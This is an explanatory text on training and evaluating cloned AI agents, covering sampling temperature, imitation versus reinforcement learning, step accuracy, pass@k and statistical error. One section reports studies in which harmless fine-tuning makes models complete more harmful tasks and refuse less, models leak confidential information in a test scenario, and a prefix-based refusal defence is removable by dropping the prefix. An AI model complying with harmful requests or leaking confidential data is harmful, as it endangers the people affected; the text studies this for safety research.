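A temperature below 1 makes probable actions more probable. Suppose an expert makes the right move 60% of the time and each of four wrong moves 10% of the time. A clone that samples at a temperature of 0.5 makes the right move 90% of the time. Over ten such moves, its chance of making no mistake is about 35%, compared with 0.6% for the expert.

This is how the smoother flight-simulator clones could improve on their pilots. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed a similar effect in chess. A transformer trained on game records sometimes played better than every player in the data when sampled at low temperature. The method works only if the errors are scattered. If the expert makes the same wrong move 60% of the time, lowering the temperature makes that move more common.

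Keeping only the expert's successes, as rejection sampling does, can improve a clone even when the expert's errors are not random and it usually chooses badly, as long as it sometimes succeeds. However, neither filtering nor a lower temperature can raise the probability of an action from zero.

A clone can also combine what different experts know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes models that draw on specialists in different fields, or combine their knowledge to handle new cases. Its framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the experts had. For that, an agent generally has to try things and find out which work.

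The small agents in *ZeroHero* give some evidence of what reinforcement learning adds. In one of its environments, a version of ALFWorld, the agent receives an incomplete request and has to ask for the missing details. On 134 tasks outside the training data, the expert completed 67.9% and a 10-million-parameter clone completed 67.2%. After reinforcement learning, a 5-million-parameter agent averaged 74.4% across three training runs, a small improvement of about nine tasks over the expert.

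The difference was larger in a version of the survival game Crafter where the agent saw the screen instead of a text description. After cloning, a 12.6-million-parameter agent averaged 8.96 of the 22 achievements. Reinforcement learning raised this to 18.48 after 50 million decisions and 19.19 after a billion. The agent collected a diamond, which requires a series of tool upgrades, in more than 25% of episodes only after about 55 million decisions. This may be a new strategy, or reinforcement learning may have strengthened something the expert did occasionally. Counting the diamonds in the expert's recordings would help show which.

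### Imitation and reinforcement learning on unfamiliar tasks

Many researchers hold that models memorise their training data under SFT but learn skills that generalise under reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces this view to a 2025 study by Chu and colleagues, and argues that several comparisons of the two methods were unfair to SFT. Some used training runs that were too short, data of uneven quality, or small or older models. Others measured whether a model kept its old abilities rather than whether its new skill generalised.

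Lin and colleagues repeated part of the original comparison with better demonstrations, which combined varied names for the moves with written reasoning before each answer. All training puzzles had one box on a 6 × 6 grid. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's success rate (%) on other kinds of Sokoban puzzle.

| Training | Numbered moves | Larger grid | Two boxes | Larger grid and two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
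| Fixed prompt, answers only | 0 | 64 | 35 | 19 |
| Varied prompts, answers only | 89 | 53 | 33 | 9 |
| Varied prompts and reasoning | 98 | 74 | 58 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69 | 34 | 36 | 10 |

Varying the prompt taught the model to read the instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, whereas adding reasoning to the demonstrations did. This is good evidence that better demonstrations can make a clone generalise, but weak evidence that supervised fine-tuning beats reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning agent was rewarded for matching the expert's move, so it got no credit for a different solution that worked. The reasoning also came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, so the best clone benefited from both methods.

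In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched the amount of data more carefully. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had produced eight attempts at each problem. When they trained with SFT on as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, the score nearly matched that of reinforcement learning. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts made the scores equal. SFT scored higher when 90% of the attempts came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

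Hou and colleagues attribute the improvement to variety. The larger sets contained more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, and the trained models used these methods more often on other subjects. But here too, most of the best data came from a model that reinforcement learning had produced. Some of the score differences may also reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, far below chance, probably because it often failed to give its answer in the format the test expected.

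Together, the two comparisons suggest that the quantity and variety of the data explain much of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in generalisation, though neither involves long agent tasks with tools. Reinforcement learning is still valuable because it produces new attempts to learn from, including the ones that made these clones so strong.

### How much comes from pretraining

Most clones start from a pretrained language model, so a demonstration may only bring out something the model could already do. The *ZeroHero* agents had no pretraining, so their results show what demonstrations alone can teach. In WebShop, the 10-million-parameter clone reached 56.8%, while Zhang and colleagues' pretrained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters reached 41.8% to 51.6% through imitation.

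The small clone isn't necessarily better, because it had nearly three times as many demonstrated decisions (42,579 against 15,464) and a different expert and catalogue. But pretraining is clearly unnecessary for fairly good performance on a narrow task with plenty of demonstrations. It probably matters more when demonstrations are scarce. With the smallest sets (about 1,200 to 2,200 decisions), the *ZeroHero* clones completed very few purchases and at most 9.7% of the household tasks with missing details.

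Pretraining also contributed indirectly, since large pretrained models wrote the demonstrations. Training a pretrained model of the same size on the same recordings would measure pretraining's direct contribution, but Sorokin and colleagues did not do this. The comparison should also use products and instructions unlike those in the demonstrations, where general knowledge of language would be most likely to help.

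### Harmless demonstrations and harmful requests

Fine-tuning on a useful skill can also change behaviour that doesn't appear in the demonstrations. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless web or coding tasks, then asked them to carry out harmful ones. They fine-tuned the two closed-weight models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, only on code. The table shows the percentages before and after fine-tuning.

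| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | – | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | – | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

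Every model completed more harmful tasks after training. Part of the increase is greater skill, since the untrained open models could complete only 2% to 5% of ordinary web tasks. GLM and Qwen completed many more harmful web tasks even though they refused slightly more often. Refusal rates on code are better evidence of a change in willingness, and they fell for all five models. The experiment doesn't show that agent data is especially harmful, because it has no comparison with an equal amount of other harmless training data.

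Models may still recognise harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless examples. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. A simple classifier fitted to each original model's internal activations could still separate harmful from harmless requests in the fine-tuned versions, based on activations at the end of the request. But just before the answer began, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones, and the shift was larger in models that complied more. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which harmless training examples weakened a model's safety training when their internal representations resembled those of harmful data.

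Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, adds a prefix to the start of the model's response. They first tried starting every response with "I can't". The fine-tuned Llama then refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. PING instead has a language model propose 100 short prefixes over 20 rounds and keeps the one with the best combined score for completing harmless tasks and refusing harmful ones. The chosen prefixes raised refusal rates by an average of 68.3 points on web tasks and 44.6 on code, while ordinary performance fell by 1.8 points. PING changes only the finished model's context, not its weights, so anyone who can run the model without the prefix can remove the protection.

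### Filtering out the harmful steps

If harmless demonstrations can weaken a model's refusals, removing harmful actions from a dataset may not make it safe to train on. Dixit (2026) tested this in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* by training Llama 3.3 70B on sets of about 1,000 artificial tool-use trajectories. In some trajectories, the agent stopped another agent's process or used resources without permission. The trajectories contained only instructions, tool calls and results, with no reasoning. Dixit then placed each trained model in an invented workplace scenario where it could leak confidential information.

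| Training data | Leaked information (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9 |
| The same trajectories with harmful actions removed | 24.6 |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5 |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0 |
| ToolACE, a public set of tool-use examples | 7.3 |

The first two training sets differ only in the harmful steps, so those steps seem to have contributed little to the leaking. Gemini also wrote the trajectories in both sets and removed the harmful actions. Dixit suggests that the instruction to behave badly affected the whole trajectory, including steps that look innocent. Training on honest solutions written under a dishonest prompt had a similar effect in an earlier experiment, but those solutions included reasoning, which these trajectories lack and which could have transmitted the effect.

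Comparing the filtered data with the harmless Gemini data shows that how the trajectories were made matters, but not why. The filter may have missed subtler harmful steps. Deleting steps also leaves gaps, which could teach the model to act without checking first. A useful control would be to delete the same number of ordinary steps from the harmless trajectories and check whether leaking rises.

Even Gemini's harmless trajectories more than tripled the leaking rate, so bad instructions can't be the whole explanation. A model trained to call tools without reasoning may be more likely to act on whatever it finds. ToolACE had a much smaller effect, but it differs in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the cause. A general loss of safety training doesn't explain the differences either, because all the trained models' scores on broad safety tests fell by similar amounts.

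The comparison between Gemini and Claude is better matched, because both wrote harmless trajectories for the same tasks from the same instructions. Their results are barely distinguishable given the margins of error, which cover only repeated answers to a single test prompt. Other prompts or training runs could change the order. The jump from 4.6% to about 25% is much less likely to be chance, but it may be specific to this scenario. Blackmail stayed below 3% for every model, and none showed scheming or pretended to be aligned in the other tests.

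## Checking a cloned agent

Testing a clone on recorded demonstrations takes the fewest resources and needs no working environment. These tests measure how well the clone predicts an expert's actions, not whether it completes tasks. Live tests measure task success directly, but they take more resources and their results vary from run to run.

### Loss on held-out demonstrations

Held-out loss is the cloning loss on demonstrations that the developer kept out of training. It measures how improbable an expert's actions are under the learned policy on new tasks, given the expert's own history. It can reveal that the model isn't learning, but it is a poor way to choose a checkpoint.

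Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on expert trajectories for up to 50 passes over the data and tested checkpoints along the way. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, held-out loss reached its minimum within the first few passes, then rose steadily. Task success often kept improving long afterwards, sometimes until near the end of training, so stopping at the lowest loss would have missed the best agents. A few late checkpoints, however, did much worse.

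One likely reason is that the loss depends on the learner's confidence. These agents always wrote their most probable token, so their behaviour depended only on which token ranked first. Suppose an early checkpoint faces ten choices between two commands. It gives the expert's command a probability of 0.6 in eight of them and 0.4 in the other two, so it agrees with the expert eight times and has an average loss of 0.59. A later checkpoint gives the expert's command 0.99 in nine choices and 0.0001 in the tenth. It agrees nine times, but its average loss is higher, at 0.93.

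Experiments with a robot arm gave similar results. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), four kinds of clone made smaller errors on held-out actions and succeeded more often as the number of demonstrations rose from 12 to 200. But the error mostly reflected how much data the clone had seen, and it did not predict success among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations.

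Training software often reports token accuracy too. *What Broke & Why* points out that teacher forcing tends to make this look high.

### Agreement with the expert's next action

Researchers test agreement by giving the agent a recorded history and comparing its next action with the expert's. They usually call the result step accuracy.

Comparing an agent's actions with recorded ones can underrate the agent, because most tests accept only the recorded action. In the calendar repair, an agent that opened `test_dates.py` before `dates.py` would lose a point for a reasonable choice. *MobiBench* (2025) found an average of 2.95 valid actions per step in phone tasks. An agent that chose evenly among three valid actions would match the recording only a third of the time without making a mistake. Requiring every step to match is stricter still. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*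 (2025) cites an agent that scored 12% by this standard and 36% when it ran live. The recordings can also be wrong. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports errors in roughly 20% of the actions in AndroidControl, a widely used set of phone recordings.

Agreement with the expert can also overstate how well an agent performs. The test history contains only the expert's actions, so the agent never has to deal with its own mistakes, and the test doesn't reveal covariate shift. In *Where to Look* (2026), a model that moves through a scene to find a target viewpoint matched the expert on 72.1% of recorded steps but completed only 9.4% of live episodes, which took about 30 decisions each.

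Both errors seem to affect that result. If every mismatch made the episode fail and mismatches were spread evenly, the model would complete 0.721³⁰ of its episodes, or about 0.005%. It completed far more, so many of its mismatches must have been harmless, recoverable or concentrated in particular episodes.

Yang and colleagues combine the two problems in one bound:

J ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

J is the chance of completing a live task, H is the maximum number of steps, and M is the agreement. η is the probability that the agent gives to valid actions other than the recorded one. C is the largest ratio, over all situations, of how often the agent reaches a situation to how often it appears in the recordings. The expression in brackets is the chance of an invalid action on a recorded step, and the bound adds it up over the task.

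With M = 0.6, η = 0.35 and C = 1, the agent completes a five-step task at least 75% of the time. With the same agreement but η = 0.1, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also assumes that the agent only reaches situations that appear in the recordings, but real agents often reach others. Its main use is to show why two agents with equal agreement can differ so much in live tests.

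### How well agreement predicts live success

*System1-Arena* (2026) shows how large those differences can be. Nine models had step accuracies between 67.4% and 71.3%, but their live success rates ranged from 5.7% to 32.9%. Three of them had the same step accuracy, 67.8%, but succeeded live in 26.5%, 17.4% and 5.7% of tasks.

Changes in training can even move the two measures in opposite directions. The table shows three examples from phone agents, two of them from *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The live test is AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks.

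| Study | Comparison | Agreement (%) | Live success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Ordinary SFT, then SFT with more weight on actions | 45.7, 44.5 | 5.2, 13.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | Before and after SFT | 52.4, 43.2 | 14.9, 21.7 |
| Lu and colleagues | SFT, then reinforcement learning on recorded steps instead | 56.1, 59.0 | 21.7, 15.7 |

The live results differ by seven to nine tasks, so no single row is conclusive. The second row also depends on the choice of recordings. On AndroidControl, the same fine-tuning raised agreement from 52.7% to 56.1%.

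Agreement is a better guide to live success across a wider range of models. Yang and colleagues compared checkpoints from reinforcement learning and found a correlation of 0.76 between agreement and live success. The correlation was 0.89 for runs with a penalty for moving away from the cloned starting model, and 0.63 for runs without one. This suggests that agreement is more dependable for policies that stay close to the demonstrations. *OpenCUA* (2025) measured agreement on 100 desktop tasks, accepting several actions at each step, and also found a clear positive relation with live success when agents had at most 15 steps. A short limit gives agents fewer steps to recover from mistakes, which makes the live test more like the recorded one.

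Lu and colleagues tried to improve the test by keeping the agent's own reasoning and actions in the context. Their version also ends the attempt at the first mismatch with the expert. Across the models they compared, this score explained 93% of the variation in AndroidWorld success, while ordinary agreement explained 47% on one set of recordings and 40% on another. But ending at the first mismatch also changes what the score measures, since it rewards unbroken runs of correct actions.

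Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation*, come closer to isolating the effect of the history. They score every step, and use the agent's own record of an earlier step only where its action matched the expert's. Across six agents, this score also tracked live success more closely than ordinary agreement. Agreement measured this way was higher for all eight models listed, by up to 3.7 points. An expert's history can therefore lower an agent's score as well as raise it, because the agent has to continue a record written in an unfamiliar way.

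Agreement with the expert is good enough for rejecting weak models and finding the kinds of step where a clone fails, but not for choosing between two clones that score within a few points of each other.

### Success once, at least once, or every time

In a live test, the agent chooses every action and a program or a person checks the result. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is useful when something, such as a reliable set of tests, can identify the successful attempt. Pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

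Suppose one agent always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others, while a second agent has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With four attempts, the first agent's pass@4 and pass^4 are still 50%, while the second agent's pass@4 is 94% and its pass^4 is 6%. The second agent would be better for generating candidate repairs that tests can check, and the first would be better for a job where users need to know which tasks the agent can do.

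The choice of measure can change which agent looks better. Qu and colleagues found that when phone agents reasoned before each action, a single sampled action matched the expert's less often, but at least one of eight samples matched it more often. Reasoning helped on steps where the agents were unreliable and introduced errors on steps they had usually got right.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) notes that final success doesn't show how reliably an agent carried out the task. A developer should record repeated actions, failed tool calls and the number of steps, as well as whether the agent succeeded.

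### How much of a difference is chance

Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 89 tasks, the number in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and its success rate is 10%. The standard error, which measures how far the score typically falls from the true rate, is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 89) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. A two-point gain is fewer than two extra tasks. If another agent scores 12% and the two errors are independent, the difference between the agents has a standard error of 4.7 points, so the gain shows little.

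*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) formally separates the error due to luck in the attempts from the error due to the choice of tasks. Suppose the agent solves a fifth of the tasks half the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, luck contributes 2.4 points of standard error and the choice of tasks contributes 2.1, for a total of 3.2. Making sixteen attempts per task reduces the error from luck to 0.6 but doesn't change the error from the choice of tasks, so the total falls only to 2.2.

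Zhang and colleagues' error margins for ActObs, which also trains on observations, leave out the error from the choice of tasks. That is reasonable for comparing agents on those 89 tasks, but the margins don't show whether a lead would hold on others. The tests also have time limits measured in real time, so a slow server can lower a score.

More attempts with the same trained model don't show how much a result depends on the training run, so *ThunderSync* (2026) evaluates three separately trained models, with three attempts per task for each. It reruns an attempt only when the infrastructure failed, and counts refusals and exhausted budgets as agent failures.

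Chance affects scores on larger benchmarks too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the experimenters picked. Always choosing the most probable token did not remove the variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, which found that about 9 runs are needed to detect a two-point gain and 36 to detect a one-point gain. Many published scores come from far less testing. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld among the influential benchmarks that reported results without confidence intervals.

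Comparing agents task by task measures the difference between them more precisely, without extra attempts. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), one model solved 83 of 200 tasks in one condition and 82 in another, but the outcome changed on 53 tasks, so it must have solved 27 only in the first condition and 26 only in the second. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points if the scores are treated as independent, but 3.6 if the outcomes are paired by task. The 53 changes don't show that the condition mattered, because some outcomes would also change if the model repeated the test in the same condition.

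### Changing one part of the context at a time

To find the cause of a low score, a developer can take about 100 recorded steps from different tasks and list every acceptable next action for each. The developer then runs the agent several times on the original context and several times on a version with one change. Some changes can be harmless, such as a new observation that calls for the same action, to show how much editing the context by itself affects the agent's answers.

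The table starts with a check of the training data, since a fault there could produce several of the other symptoms.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Distinguishing test | First repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't stop, or writes invalid calls even on training tasks | Faulty loss mask or chat template | Decode the supervised tokens, and compare the training context with the harness's | Correct the conversion and retrain |
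| It repeats an action after the screen has changed | The copycat problem | Keep the history, but change the observation so that another action is right | Add demonstrations where the expert changes course |
| One mistake leads to more | Imitation of errors, or no practice in recovering | Plant an error and its real consequences in a correct history | Train on expert corrections, with the errors masked |
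| It loses track of long tasks | Missing information, or an unfamiliar form of history | Remove earlier reasoning, then restore its facts in a short note | Keep the facts in the context, or train on the shorter history |
| It behaves well under only one system prompt | Behaviour tied to the training prompt | Reword the system prompt without changing its rules | Train with varied prompts |
| Its calls fail in another harness | A memorised tool format | Rename the tools and change the call syntax, but not what the tools do | Translate the calls, or train on several formats |
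| It guesses instead of checking | The expert had hidden information | Add the missing fact to the context | Supply the fact, or demonstrate how to find it |
| It agrees with the expert but fails live | Covariate shift | Replace the expert's history with the learner's own | Collect expert actions in situations the learner reaches |

A planted error has to fit the rest of the context. If the history shows an edit to the wrong function, later views of the file must include that edit. Otherwise, the agent may be reacting to the contradiction. A second version of the history, in which someone also corrects the error, helps to separate the effect of imitating the error from the effect of having to repair it. If the agent still does worse after the correction, it is probably imitating the error, since it has nothing left to repair.

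It is best to introduce the learner's own history in two stages. The first stage, which Qu and colleagues use, includes that history only where the learner's actions matched the expert's, so the wording and reasoning change but the environment stays the same. In the second, the learner also continues from the results of actions that differed from the expert's. If performance falls in the first stage, the learner has trouble with its own writing. If it falls only in the second, the more likely cause is that the demonstrations don't cover those situations.

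The tests that alter the context use a finished model, so the developer still has to check any repair by retraining one agent with it and one without it, on the same amount of data, and then running both on the same live tasks.
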